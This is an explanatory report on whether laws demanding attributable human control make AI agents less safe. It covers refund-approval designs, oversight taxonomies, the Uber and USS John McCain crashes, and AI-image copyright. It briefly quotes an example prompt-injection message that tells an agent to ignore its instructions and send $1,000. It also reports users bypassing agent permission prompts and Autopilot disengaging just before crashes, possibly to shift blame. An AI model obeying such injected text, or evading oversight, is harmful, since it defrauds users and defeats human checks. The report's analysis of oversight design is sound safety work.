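# Do legal demands for attributable human control make AI agents less safe?

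## The claim and what it would take to show it

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as running commands or making payments, to complete a task someone gave it. Lawmakers and regulators want people to keep making or controlling important decisions in areas such as copyright, weapons policy, finance and those covered by the European Union's AI Act. They often also want proof, which requires attributable human control, an arrangement in which an outsider can show which person made or authorised a given decision. Critics suspect that this demand makes agents less safe by leading builders to choose designs that make the responsible person easy to identify but let errors through more often.

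*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) comes close to making this claim. It sorts systems by how person and machine share the work, and concludes that the arrangements with the clearest responsibility are also the hardest to explain. But this is a trade-off between responsibility and explainability, and it would take several more steps to show that it leads to greater harm.

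### One refund, two designs

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives refund approval as an example of a task that suits an agent. It illustrates its safety checks with a message that tells the system to ignore its instructions and send $1,000 to the sender's account. A retailer that uses an agent for refunds could require a manager to click to approve each one before any money moves. Or it could set automatic limits on the size and frequency of refunds, let the agent pay anything within them, and have someone check a sample afterwards.

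Companies can already buy the parts for both. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*, a documentation page from the payments company, describes what happens when an agent using a specially tagged key tries to issue a refund. By default, Stripe interrupts the action and sends a request to a designated reviewer. The refund goes through if the reviewer approves it, and the request expires if nobody does so within 14 days. Administrators can instead require approval only above a certain amount or rate, block refunds outright, or delete the rule.

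The manager's click is an approval step, where the system pauses until a person accepts or rejects a proposed action. An enforced checkpoint is any stop that the agent cannot skip, whether or not a person decides what happens next. A rule that rejects every refund above $500 is an enforced checkpoint that involves no person.

"Human control" can mean the power to change an outcome, the chance of noticing an error, or the ability to name who decided. Requiring a manager to click before each refund is issued guarantees only the first and third, because she can stop any refund and the record names her whether or not she looked. She may still miss a bad refund if the request shows a name and an amount but not the customer's history, or if it is the three-hundredth that day.

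Work on oversight supports distinguishing a nameable overseer from an effective one. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts four conditions for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access (being able to know what is happening), self-control and fitting intentions. Being nameable is not among them. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) explains that people still want a name because someone who would bear the consequences of a mistake has a reason to prevent it. That reasoning applies only if the person can do something about the mistake. Under the test in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a manager who neither understands the system nor can change it does not carry real responsibility, even if the organisation chart assigns it to them.

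The limits, by contrast, stop large refunds even when the staff are tired. The person who samples refunds may notice a mistake, but only after the money has gone. Although nobody approved that particular refund, somebody decided that refunds of its size need no approval, and Stripe logs changes to the rules as well as approvals and denials. So the limits can also form a legible design, meaning that an outsider can tell from the records who decided what and when, even if not why the machine proposed it. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) describes a fuller version, "decision journals" that record human approvals and overrides alongside the agent's inputs and actions.

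### In, on and out of the loop

Most legal and engineering writing describes human control in terms of a "loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to several sources. In aviation, the human was there to prevent harm; in debates on autonomous weapons, to authorise consequential acts; and in machine learning, to supply feedback for training. Someone who asks for "a human in the loop" may mean any of these roles.

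In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) offer a cleaner test based on what happens if the person does nothing. If the system then produces nothing, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If the system carries on but the person could have stopped or changed it, the person is on the loop and works as a switch. The retailer's manager is a gate. The employee who samples last week's refunds is on the loop, but at a delay, and can correct only future refunds. Baum and Laux also count people who set limits in advance as on the loop, provided that people can inspect the results and revise the limits. Chiodo and colleagues call a system out of the loop when it never consults anyone and nobody can intervene.

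Having a human in the loop is not necessarily safer than having one on the loop. Baum and Laux point out that a person who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgment, is in the loop but is not an overseer. This is rubber-stamping, which differs from automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when there is evidence against it. A manager who rubber-stamps never opens the customer's file, while one with automation bias may open it, see that the order never existed, and side with the agent anyway. Showing more information on the screen might help the manager with automation bias, but it won't help the one who doesn't read it.

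### What "less safe" has to mean

For this claim, a design is less safe if it brings more expected harm than a feasible alternative for the same task. Expected harm is the sum of each kind of harm's probability times its size. Under the Learned Hand formula, a similar calculation in American negligence law, a party is negligent if the burden of a precaution is smaller than the probability of the harm times the loss. Htin applies this formula to oversight in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*. An agent that refuses every refund never pays a fraudster, but it is not a feasible alternative because it does not do the retailer's task.

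A comparison of designs should measure the harm that gets through as well as the catch rate, the share of harmful actions that a reviewer or an automatic check stops. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent proposes 100 bad refunds a month, 95 of them for $40 and five for $1,000, for a total of $8,800. A manager who catches one in five, regardless of size, lets through $7,040 on average. A $500 limit stops only the five large refunds, a catch rate of 5 percent, but lets through only $3,800. The manager's approval is the safer design only if she catches more than about 57 percent of the bad refunds.

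The figures make the limit look somewhat better than it is. The limit also turns away honest customers with large claims, which harms them, and a fraudster who learns of it will ask for $499. But the figures show that an approval step can catch more errors and still be the more dangerous design, because safety depends on which errors it catches as well as how many.

### Three links

Spelled out, the claim is a chain:

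1. **The legal link.** The law demands proof that a person made the decision.
2. **The building link.** Builders supply the cheapest proof that will pass, typically an approval step with a log.
3. **The safety link.** The resulting design does worse than a feasible alternative that the same law disfavours.

All of these conditions must hold in the same field. If the safer design would have met the legal requirements just as easily, the agent is less safe because of the builder's poor choice, not because of the law.

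Refunds are a poor example of legal demands making AI agents less safe. American law requires listed companies to keep accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization", as Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ and SEC Publish Second Edition of "A Resource Guide"* sets out. Clicking to approve each refund looks like specific authorization, but a written limit looks like general authorization, so a retailer that insists on the click can hardly attribute that choice to the statute.

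The claim depends on laws that require a particular form of human control, whether or not that control is effective. Good evidence would be a rule, a regulator's guidance or a court decision that rejects a well-controlled system because no individual decided the case at hand, or that accepts a signature regardless of what the signatory examined. A text that accepts general authorization, or that requires the overseer to be able to oversee the system in practice, would count against the claim.

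Commentators disagree about whether the AI Act requires effective human oversight or only a human's presence. Htin groups it with a California proposal on critical infrastructure, as laws that require a human to be present without ensuring that the human can oversee the system. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads the Act's oversight article as requiring a person who can override the system. It cites draft European Commission guidelines under which adding someone who cannot overturn the output does not take a system out of the high-risk class. This reading seems to fit the wording better. But the paper adds that until late 2027 only contracts will determine whether a given human fallback is real, if anything does. Even a law that requires effective oversight may do little for safety while nobody checks compliance.

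The best evidence for the building link would be a change in the law followed by a change in design, with costs and technology roughly constant. Failing that, one could compare a vendor's products across jurisdictions, or find internal documents that cite the law as the reason for a design. The case for the link would be weaker if approval steps appeared where no law requires them, or if builders went well beyond the minimum needed to prove human control. A law could also have the opposite effect. Chiodo and colleagues want regulators to specify richer forms of human involvement because developers would then have a reason to build them.

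The safety link is the easiest to test, at least in principle. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) suggests having overseers monitor a system for a set period and recording whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly, or comparing several oversight designs. For systems already in use, Mitchell and colleagues list signals that are easier to collect, such as whether reviewers catch planted errors and whether review times shrink while approval rates stay the same. These results settle little without a rival design for comparison. A manager who misses most fraudulent refunds is a concern, but the claim fails if every workable alternative misses more.

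Alternatives have been proposed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that people cannot approve each action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends human decisions at defined points, scaled to the risk and reversibility of the action, along with monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight. Whether the law disfavours such designs is a separate question, and the answer will be different for a missile than for a copyright registration.

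### Two rival views

Defenders of legal demands disagree with the critics and think the demands make agents safer. Stops take time and annoy people, so firms and users remove them when they can, unless the law requires them. There is decent evidence that firms and users do remove stops. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions with the company's coding agent, which used to ask permission before acting, began with the permission prompts bypassed altogether. In August 2026 Anthropic itself began dropping the prompts as the default on most of its plans.

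Anthropic replaced approval prompts with an automatic check, which in its own tests stopped far more dangerous commands than human reviewers did. Users had been approving 97 percent of permission prompts, which could mean that they were rubber-stamping them or that most of the commands were harmless. The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent proposed, so people do object at some approval steps. Anthropic sells the product and has an interest in fewer interruptions. Still, a firm that removes an approval step does not always leave the agent unchecked.

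Much of this dispute arises because the two sides compare the legally required stop with different alternatives. Critics compare it with the best design a firm could feasibly build, while defenders compare it with what the firm would have built without the requirement. Both could be right, because a manager's click could be less safe than well-chosen limits but much safer than giving an agent unrestricted access to the company's bank account. The defenders' comparison matters a good deal to a legislator, because repealing a rule does not oblige anyone to build the better design.

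The other rival view is that law has little effect here, because companies respond mainly to cost and customers. OpenAI presents its automatic safeguards as a way to manage privacy and reputational risks. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises matching approval to the size of the risk, so that read-only operations run freely, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and financial transactions need stricter approval. An engineer who followed that advice would add an approval step for refunds without any legal advice.

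The two best cases for this view come from customer service, and law plays no part in either. Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* describes a 17-day randomised experiment in 2024 at Taobao, the Chinese shopping site, in which 302 workers supervised an AI agent on suitable chats while 345 others handled every chat themselves. Service became faster but no better overall. Human intervention worked when a question was beyond the agent's abilities but generally failed when the customer was already frustrated. By one account, managers at Klarna, a payments firm, replaced most customer service representatives with AI to cut costs, then brought people back when the system struggled with complex problems.

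If that pattern is general, the building link does not hold, and repealing the legal demand would leave most agents as they are. But customer service is lightly regulated compared with banking or weapons, so law probably matters least there. Anthropic's rollout is harder to interpret. The company switched individual and team users to the automatic check first and left it optional for large enterprise customers, to give their administrators time to review the change. Legal departments may have prompted that caution, or Anthropic may be careful with its biggest accounts.

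## Why a traceable decision and real control can come apart

Whatever a company's reason for adding an approval step, the record names a person but doesn't show how much she could affect the result. Chiodo and colleagues try to define the difference between being named and having control, using a concept from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what machines can compute.

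### Three ways to consult a person

The device is the oracle machine, which follows fixed rules like an ordinary program but at certain points writes a question on a separate tape, pauses, and continues from whatever answer an outside source, the "oracle", puts there. In this version the developer builds the machine and a human plays the oracle. The human need not be wise or even consistent. She may be tired or toss a coin. The developer cannot predict her answers, and if he could, he would have programmed them in and left her out.

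The machine's possible courses form a tree, which forks wherever different answers would send the machine different ways. A question is a *real query* if the tree forks there and at least two of the branches lead to different sets of possible outputs. A route planner that asks for the driver's favourite colour and ignores the answer has not made a real query. Neither has one that runs different code for each colour but always ends with the same route. The human can also answer any question with an emergency stop, which halts the machine with no output, but the definition does not count stopping as an output.

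Systems fall into three kinds, depending on how many real queries they make. Under *trivial monitoring*, the machine makes none, so the person can halt it but cannot otherwise change its output. Under *endpoint approval*, which Chiodo and colleagues call "endpoint action", the machine does its work, makes exactly one real query, and halts with the answer as its output. Under *involved interaction*, it makes more than one, often with no limit set in advance.

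For example, a driver might want to visit her sibling. Under trivial monitoring, she enters the start and destination, the planner returns one route, and she takes it or ignores it. Under endpoint approval, the planner offers several routes, with labels such as "fastest" or "most fuel efficient", and she picks one. Under involved interaction, she types only that she wants to see her sibling. She then answers questions about when she is travelling, when she has to be there, what she needs to bring and whether anyone is coming along, and the later questions depend on her earlier answers. The planner may then suggest a driving route, the train because traffic is bad, another day closer to the sibling's birthday, or not travelling because of the weather.

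The retailer's manager from the refund example, who can only accept or reject, is doing trivial monitoring, yet she is in the loop on Baum and Laux's test. Her role would count as endpoint approval if she could choose between a full refund, a partial one and a voucher. The classification also depends on what counts as an output, which a mathematician can stipulate but a regulator would have to argue about. If her rejection sends the customer a letter of refusal, the system has two possible outputs and her click becomes a real query.

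Other cases are also hard to classify, as Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a machine has to guess the sum of two unknown whole numbers. Asking whether the first is even rules nothing out, but then asking whether the second is even settles whether the sum is even. The second question alone would also rule nothing out, so nobody can tell whether a question is real by looking at it in isolation. Similarly, 20 yes-or-no questions fixed in advance look like involved interaction. Mathematically, they are close to a single choice from a list of about a million options, though the two are obviously different for a human.

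A more serious limitation is that the definition depends only on the answers a person could give, not on the ones she gives. A driver who always takes the top route without reading the others still faces a real query on each trip, so the formalism alone cannot detect rubber-stamping. Chiodo and colleagues sensibly treat a lender that mechanically follows a credit score as having slid back into trivial monitoring, but that judgement relies on facts about the lender's behaviour that the definition of a real query leaves out.

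### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction. Each question the machine asks must be in terms a human can follow, so it reveals something about what the machine is doing at that point. This turns one large black box into a chain of smaller ones. The person can also spot trouble sooner, for instance when a credit-scoring system asks about something irrelevant to the assessment.

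The drawback is that responsibility becomes harder to assign. When a person signs off only once, she decides at the start to use the system and at the end whether to use its output, so an outsider can see what she contributed. Over 40 exchanges, each answer changes the next question and each question changes how she sees the problem. If the result is bad, it may be impossible to say which step was to blame. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off "unavoidable".

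They argue for that word but do not prove that it is right. Their formalism precisely defines real queries and kinds of system, but it does not define responsibility or explainability, so no theorem could connect the two. They describe their results as almost entirely theoretical, and they did not measure how well anyone could explain or attribute decisions under the three arrangements.

The part about explainability is easier to doubt, because an agent can show its reasoning without asking anyone anything. If it logs each step and then asks for one signature, an outsider can see who approved the decision and get a fair amount of explanation. The log may misrepresent how the agent reached its proposal, but the questions in an involved interaction also reveal little about its reasoning. From the question "When are you travelling?", the driver can learn that the date matters, but not how the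 planner will use it.

The route planner deals with only one driver, so it is clear which human took part, however long the exchange goes on. But it becomes unclear how much of the result was hers and how much was the machine's. This matters if legal responsibility depends on how much a person contributed, but much less if it depends only on who authorised the result. When several people take part, it can also become unclear who they were, though requiring one of them to sign at the end would still attach a name to the result.

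Chiodo and colleagues think that better logs may not help, because a log records the exchange but not the influence of each answer. They are only half right, because the machine in their model is deterministic. An investigator could replay the log up to the disputed answer, change that answer, and see what the machine would have done next. Replay cannot supply the human's answers to any new questions that follow, but the investigator could ask her or try plausible answers. There is already technical work in this direction, such as *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (2023), on using automated logic solvers to investigate decisions.

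Real agents act partly at random, which makes them harder to replay unless the developer also records the random choices. The human's answers may be partly random too. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) models the human judge as an oracle that can give different answers when asked the same question twice. The investigator can then at best estimate how likely the outcome would have been if one answer had been different. That estimate would still have some value, because civil courts often decide cases on the balance of probabilities.

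A short, well-documented process also does not guarantee that someone is responsible. Suppose a payment needs the approval of either of two managers, and both click "approve". The log is complete, but neither manager could have stopped the payment alone. If people are responsible only for what they could have prevented, nobody is responsible for this payment. Jiang and Naumov (2025) study such gaps in group decisions in *Higher-Order Responsibility*. They treat whether a wider notion of responsibility would close the gap as a problem to work out for a given decision. On that approach, the gap depends on who could have done what, and the number of exchanges alone does not determine whether it exists.

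Courts can also assign responsibility without knowing the cause. British workers who developed mesothelioma, a deadly disease, had often breathed asbestos at several employers, and doctors could not tell which employer's asbestos had caused the disease. The courts held employers liable for materially increasing the risk, sometimes in proportion to the time the worker had spent with each. Chiodo and colleagues themselves offer these cases as a model for involved interaction. Critics objected that the judges had relied on policy rather than legal principle, and a legislature could reasonably share that worry. But if the model works, only some ignorance about causes is unavoidable, and courts can assign responsibility despite it.

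The trade-off therefore looks more like a tendency than something builders are forced into. A single sign-off is easier to defend in court than 40 exchanges, so a cautious builder who has to produce proof cheaply will lean towards it. That gives some support to the building link.

### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers had already raised a similar worry. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to define "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons. Like Baum and Laux, they argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is not in control. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their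 own. Applying this theory to machines, they derive two conditions that a system must meet together to be under meaningful human control.

The *tracking* condition says that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or the facts had been different, its behaviour would have changed to match. One example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but was found to be looking for snow in the background. It gave the right answers without tracking whether the animal was a wolf, so a husky in the snow would have fooled it.

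The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that people may legitimately hold her to account for those effects. If the programmers know the system's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the system, nobody meets the condition. The person need not be in control when the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink.

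A design can satisfy tracing but fail tracking. Suppose the retailer's head of refunds has a test report that could show her that the agent judges claims by the age of the customer's account, which happened to correlate with honesty in the test data. She is competent to read the report, accepts in writing that the agent's mistakes are hers, and launches it because she wants honest customers to get their money. Every wrongful refusal now traces to her. But the agent does not track honesty, so it will turn away an honest customer who signed up last week. If she also clicked to approve each decision but looked only at the account's age, her approvals would improve the paperwork without preventing the wrongful refusals.

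An approval log proves even less than tracing, since it records a name and a time but doesn't show that the person understood what they approved. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that tracing should ensure that someone along the chain is able and motivated to prevent an accident, as well as identify who is to blame afterward. A law that requires only a name secures only the part of the tracing condition that is easiest to fake.

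Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. The people whose reasons the system tracks can be designers or legislators, and changing the system's surroundings can help as much as changing the system. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful control if the road gives it a separate lane. A cap on refunds is a similar change to an AI agent's surroundings.

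Meaningful human control is not the same as safety, however. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both of the account's conditions, because the weapon does what he wants and he is plainly culpable. The account also says that how responsive a system must be and whose reasons count depend on context, so an inspector would need much more specific criteria to apply it.

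### The Uber crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with an Uber employee behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The employee's role was what Chiodo and colleagues call trivial monitoring, because she could brake or take the wheel but could not otherwise change the system's decisions.

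The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras. The time of the warning is from its report, as cited by Chiodo and colleagues.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg; it goes on to classify her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian |
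| 1.2 | The system determines that a collision is imminent and that its permitted braking cannot avoid it |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The operator gets her first warning, and a controlled slowdown begins |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

Uber's design did not allow emergency braking when it could make a crash less severe but not prevent it, and relied on the operator instead. A warning 0.2 seconds before a crash leaves roughly the minimum time a person needs to react. The operator was supposed to watch the road whether or not an alarm sounded, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named her failure to monitor as the probable cause.

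Prolonged distraction of this kind is a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people who supervise a machine pay less attention because it usually works. Chiodo and colleagues also list fatigue as a cause, but the NTSB found that fatigue was not a factor. It also blamed Uber for conditions that made such a failure likely. Uber had a camera pointed at the operator but rarely checked the footage. The company had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. Less than five months before the crash, it had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one (Fortune, 2019).

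The decision to remove the second operator shows clearly how attribution differs from safety. One operator is as good as two for showing who was in charge of the car, and perhaps better, but the NTSB found that removing the second added to the demands on the first and took away a layer of protection. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. It also changed the software, which Uber said would now have recognised Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before impact.

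Chiodo and colleagues write that both criminal and civil liability fell on the operator and that the law failed to hold Uber accountable in any way. This overstates the civil side, since Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks. Their account fits the criminal side better. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

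### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the operator's position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for the failure of a system she had little control over, which protects the technology and the people who designed, bought or deployed it. The Uber operator is an imperfect example because she could have prevented the death by doing her job, though someone who deserves some blame can also absorb blame that belongs to others.

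*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) recounts a starker case from the US Navy. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John McCain* collided with another vessel, and ten sailors died. The captain had switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer the steering between stations without realising it. The text showing which station was steering was too small for either helmsman to notice. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to putting a modified version of the same system on its destroyers.

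If the last person to touch the controls tends to get the blame, firms have a reason to make sure that person is someone else. Crootof and colleagues argue that the risk of being sued may lead makers of self-driving cars to hand control to the driver in a split-second emergency, when doing so is most dangerous. They point to 16 known cases in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact, and suggest that this may have been meant to shift blame to the driver. The timing alone doesn't prove intent, because software that disengages when it can no longer handle the situation would produce the same pattern. The handovers also didn't keep regulators away, and the federal road-safety agency cited research on human attention when it moved its investigation closer to a recall.

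*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* includes one author's recollections of advising more than 25 AI start-ups on ethics between 2020 and 2022. Several times, developers said that a given problem would be human error and not a fault in their technology, so they were not responsible for it. The recollections come from a single accelerator programme, and Chiodo and colleagues think the firms set their users up to fail without meaning to.

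A crumple zone may also fail to protect the firm. Boeing at first blamed the pilots for two crashes of its 737 Max, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Investigators then found a design flaw in the automated flight controls, and Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion after the government charged it with fraud. Shifting blame to the operator works only if nobody looks closely at the rest of the system, which is unlikely after two air disasters.

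This incentive differs from the one in the main claim because it comes from negligence law, which does not require a human decision-maker. After harm occurs, judges decide who was at fault, and they tend to blame the person in the loop. A firm might therefore add a powerless human even if every statute on human control were repealed.

### What is the person there to do?

Crootof and colleagues trace much of the trouble to lawmakers who require a human without specifying the human's role. Adding a person to a machine creates a new system that can fail in new ways. Handoffs go wrong, displays mislead, skills fade, and a slow human may hold up a fast machine without improving its decisions. Lawmakers miss these problems when they assume that the combination will have both the speed and consistency of a machine and a person's ability to handle context and surprises. Crootof and colleagues call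 this mistake the *MABA-MABA trap*, after the old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Lawmakers also find it convenient to write rules about a human, who is concrete and easy to identify.

They distinguish nine roles that a human in the loop might play. They do not sort the roles by purpose, so the last column of the table is this report's interpretation.

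| Role | What the person is there to do | What it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, adjust for unusual circumstances, counter bias | Safety and accuracy |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Safety |
| Friction | Slow the system down | Safety, where speed is the danger |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Accountability and legitimacy |
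| Accountability | Carry legal or moral responsibility | Accountability |
| Dignitary | Spare people from being judged by a machine alone | Dignity |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about automation | Appearances, sometimes more |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job | The worker |
| Interface | Help users deal with the system | Convenience |

One person often plays several of these roles, but each requires different things. To correct errors, she must be able to change the result. To justify a decision, she must understand how the machine reached it, but she doesn't need the power to change it. To absorb liability, she may only need to be present. Crootof and colleagues accept that holding her responsible can be fair if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. She would need much of this to catch mistakes as well, so a well-designed accountability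 role could also improve safety.

Having people check and correct automated decisions can be worthwhile even when they do it badly. Michigan used an automated system to accuse people of unemployment-benefit fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit found that 93 percent of the fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44 percent when a human had reviewed the case. The two sets of cases may have differed to begin with, but if the gap reflects the reviewers' work, people whose cases no human reviewed were considerably worse off.

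During the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame cathedral, the person responsible for checking the alarm lacked the means to do it properly. According to Chiodo and colleagues, French fire alarms never call the fire brigade automatically, so that a person can first rule out false alarms. At Notre-Dame, that person was an unsupervised employee on his third day, and the alert gave him no exact location. He sent a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building. More than 30 minutes passed between the first detection and the call to the brigade. The human check was meant to prevent false alarms, but it led to a far worse error by delaying the response to a real fire. A human checkpoint can therefore be dangerous even when nobody put it there to assign blame.

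It is harder to say how often lawmakers fall into the trap. Crootof and colleagues cite a count of more than 40 American government policies that require some human involvement in algorithmic decisions, but their case that such rules are careless rests on selected examples. They also think that regulation of railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices has managed the combination of people and machines fairly well. Some legislators may knowingly be pursuing something other than accuracy. A person facing prison might want a human judge even if a machine would make slightly fewer mistakes, and a statute that gives her one has not failed just because the error rate went up.

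## Copyright: recording human choices to prove authorship

Copyright law also requires a human for reasons unrelated to error rates. It gives authors the exclusive right to copy and distribute their work, and in the United States an author has to be a person. Someone who lets a machine create everything breaks no copyright rule, but can't use copyright to stop other people from copying the result. The requirement can therefore affect safety only indirectly, through what people do to avoid losing ownership.

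### Who counts as an author

American copyright protects expression but not ideas. Anyone may use the idea of a green jug shaped like an owl, but a particular drawing of one can be copyrighted. The Supreme Court has described the author as the person who "translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression". A very small amount of creativity is enough for protection, but hard work without any creativity is not.

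Stephen Thaler tested this rule by trying to register a picture that he said an AI system, the "Creativity Machine", had made on its own. The US Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 an appeals court upheld the refusal. The court relied partly on the wording of the Copyright Act, under which copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years and some rights pass to a widow or widower. These provisions make little sense if the author is a machine.

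In his *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Thaler's lawyer, Ryan Abbott, asked the Supreme Court whether AI works could be copyrighted "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person". The court declined to hear the case in March 2026. According to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), it now appears settled that an AI system cannot be the author. But Thaler claimed no part in making the picture, so his case leaves open how much a person must contribute.

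### Why prompts fall short

Most people who use image generators type a description, look at the results, change the wording and try again. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), prompts alone do not give these users enough control to be authors, at least with the technology generally available at the time.

The Copyright Office reasons from cases about commissioned work. Someone who orders a sculpture and sends the sculptor detailed suggestions is not its author. The exception is when the helper only transcribes, as in the case of a man who told a printer exactly how to combine a set of maps. He counted as the author because the printer did not change the substance of what he had expressed.

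The dispute is over whether an image generator works more like the sculptor or the printer. The Office prompted Google's Gemini for a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, with a long list of instructions about setting and style. Gemini produced the cat and the pipe but not the requested "highly detailed wood". It also filled in details the prompt left out, such as the cat's breed and pose, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. The same prompt later produced a very different cat.

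The Copyright Office thinks repeatedly revising a prompt doesn't make the user an author. It describes revising as "re-rolling" the dice, which gives her more pictures to choose from but no more control over how the system makes them. Choosing the best one doesn't make her an author either. The law professor Daniel Gervais compared that choice to walking into a gallery wanting a painting of an elephant at sunset and finding one.

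The dice comparison is the weakest part of the argument. A user who changes "trail" to "stream" and gets a stream has influenced the picture, whereas a player can't influence how dice land. But the Office can still reply that she chose the subject and the machine drew it. Three other law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag, told the Office that a sufficiently detailed prompt should make the user the author if the output reflects her original conception.

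The Office accepts that better tools could change its conclusion. If a system followed instructions so closely that its own contribution became mechanical, the user might be the author. But some systems are designed to rewrite the user's words, and the more they rewrite, the weaker her claim to be the picture's author. ChatGPT, for example, could write detailed prompts for OpenAI's image generator on the user's behalf.

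### What counts instead

A person has a much better claim to authorship if others can see her expression in the finished work. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a face and roses by hand, then had an AI system turn the drawing into a realistic image. The Copyright Office registered the result, but only for the parts of the drawing that remained clearly perceptible. The registration did not cover the lighting or the realistic lips and nose. Another applicant supplied a photograph and had an AI system apply the style of van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Office refused the application, partly because the photograph was not clearly visible in the result.

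Selecting and arranging AI-generated material can also count as authorship. Kashtanova also made a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, with images from Midjourney, another image generator. The Office protected the text and Kashtanova's selection and arrangement of the images, but not the images themselves. Arranging only two or three elements is generally not enough. A film with AI-generated special effects is still protected as a whole, even though the effects alone are not.

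Midjourney lets users select part of an image and regenerate only that part, for example to replace a trail through a meadow with a stream. The Copyright Office thinks tools like this can give users control over individual elements, and that the result may qualify for copyright depending on the case. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Office Report on Authorship & AI (PDF)* (2025), a legal blog post, welcomes this position but argues that such editing cannot be separated from repeated prompting.

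The objection has some force, because the user still describes the stream in words and Midjourney still draws it. But she decides where it goes and keeps the rest of the picture, so her choices accumulate. The difference is one of degree, which fits the Office's view that authorship depends on the degree of human control.

These rules fit poorly with the claim that legal demands favour endpoint approval. Someone who only picks one of four finished AI-generated images holds no copyright in any of them. To hold copyright in more of the work, she has to make more of the creative choices herself, which often means more involved interaction with the AI.

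### Allen v. Perlmutter

A pending case tests whether prompting an AI image generator can make someone the author of the result. Jason Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won the digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He applied to register the picture with himself as sole author and didn't mention AI, but the Copyright Office learned that he had used Midjourney because the picture had attracted national media attention.

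Allen told the Office that he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney produced images in grids of four, and he picked one and asked for variations on it. After accepting an image, he retouched it in Photoshop and increased its resolution. The Office offered to consider registering his own changes if he disclaimed the Midjourney image. He declined, and in September 2024 he sued.

Allen argues that using AI is no different from using a camera, according to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*. He relies on *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony*, an 1884 case in which the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a photograph could have no author because a machine had made it. He also argues that luck has never disqualified a photographer from being an author. An appeals court suggested in a 1951 case about engravings that a slip caused by a clap of thunder could belong to the engraver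 who chose to keep it.

The government answered in January 2026 in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). It agrees that people can be authors when they use machines, but argues that the photographer in *Sarony* earned his copyright by posing the sitter and arranging the costume and light. It adds that a photographer does not own everything the camera captures. In a later case, the copyright in a photograph of a father carrying his daughter did not cover their pose, their clothes or the church behind them. The government also argues that the engraver's slip was at least his own, whereas Allen wants to adopt what Midjourney produced.

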